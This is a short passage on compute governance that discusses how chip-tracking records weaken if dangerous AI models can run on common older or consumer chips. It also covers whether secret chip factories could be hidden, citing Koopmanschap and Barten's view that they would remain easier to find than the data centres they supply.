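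Chip records will also become less useful if dangerous models eventually need only a few older or consumer chips, which are far more common and harder to trace. Secret chip factories might become feasible once less advanced chips are good enough. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a factory would still be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.
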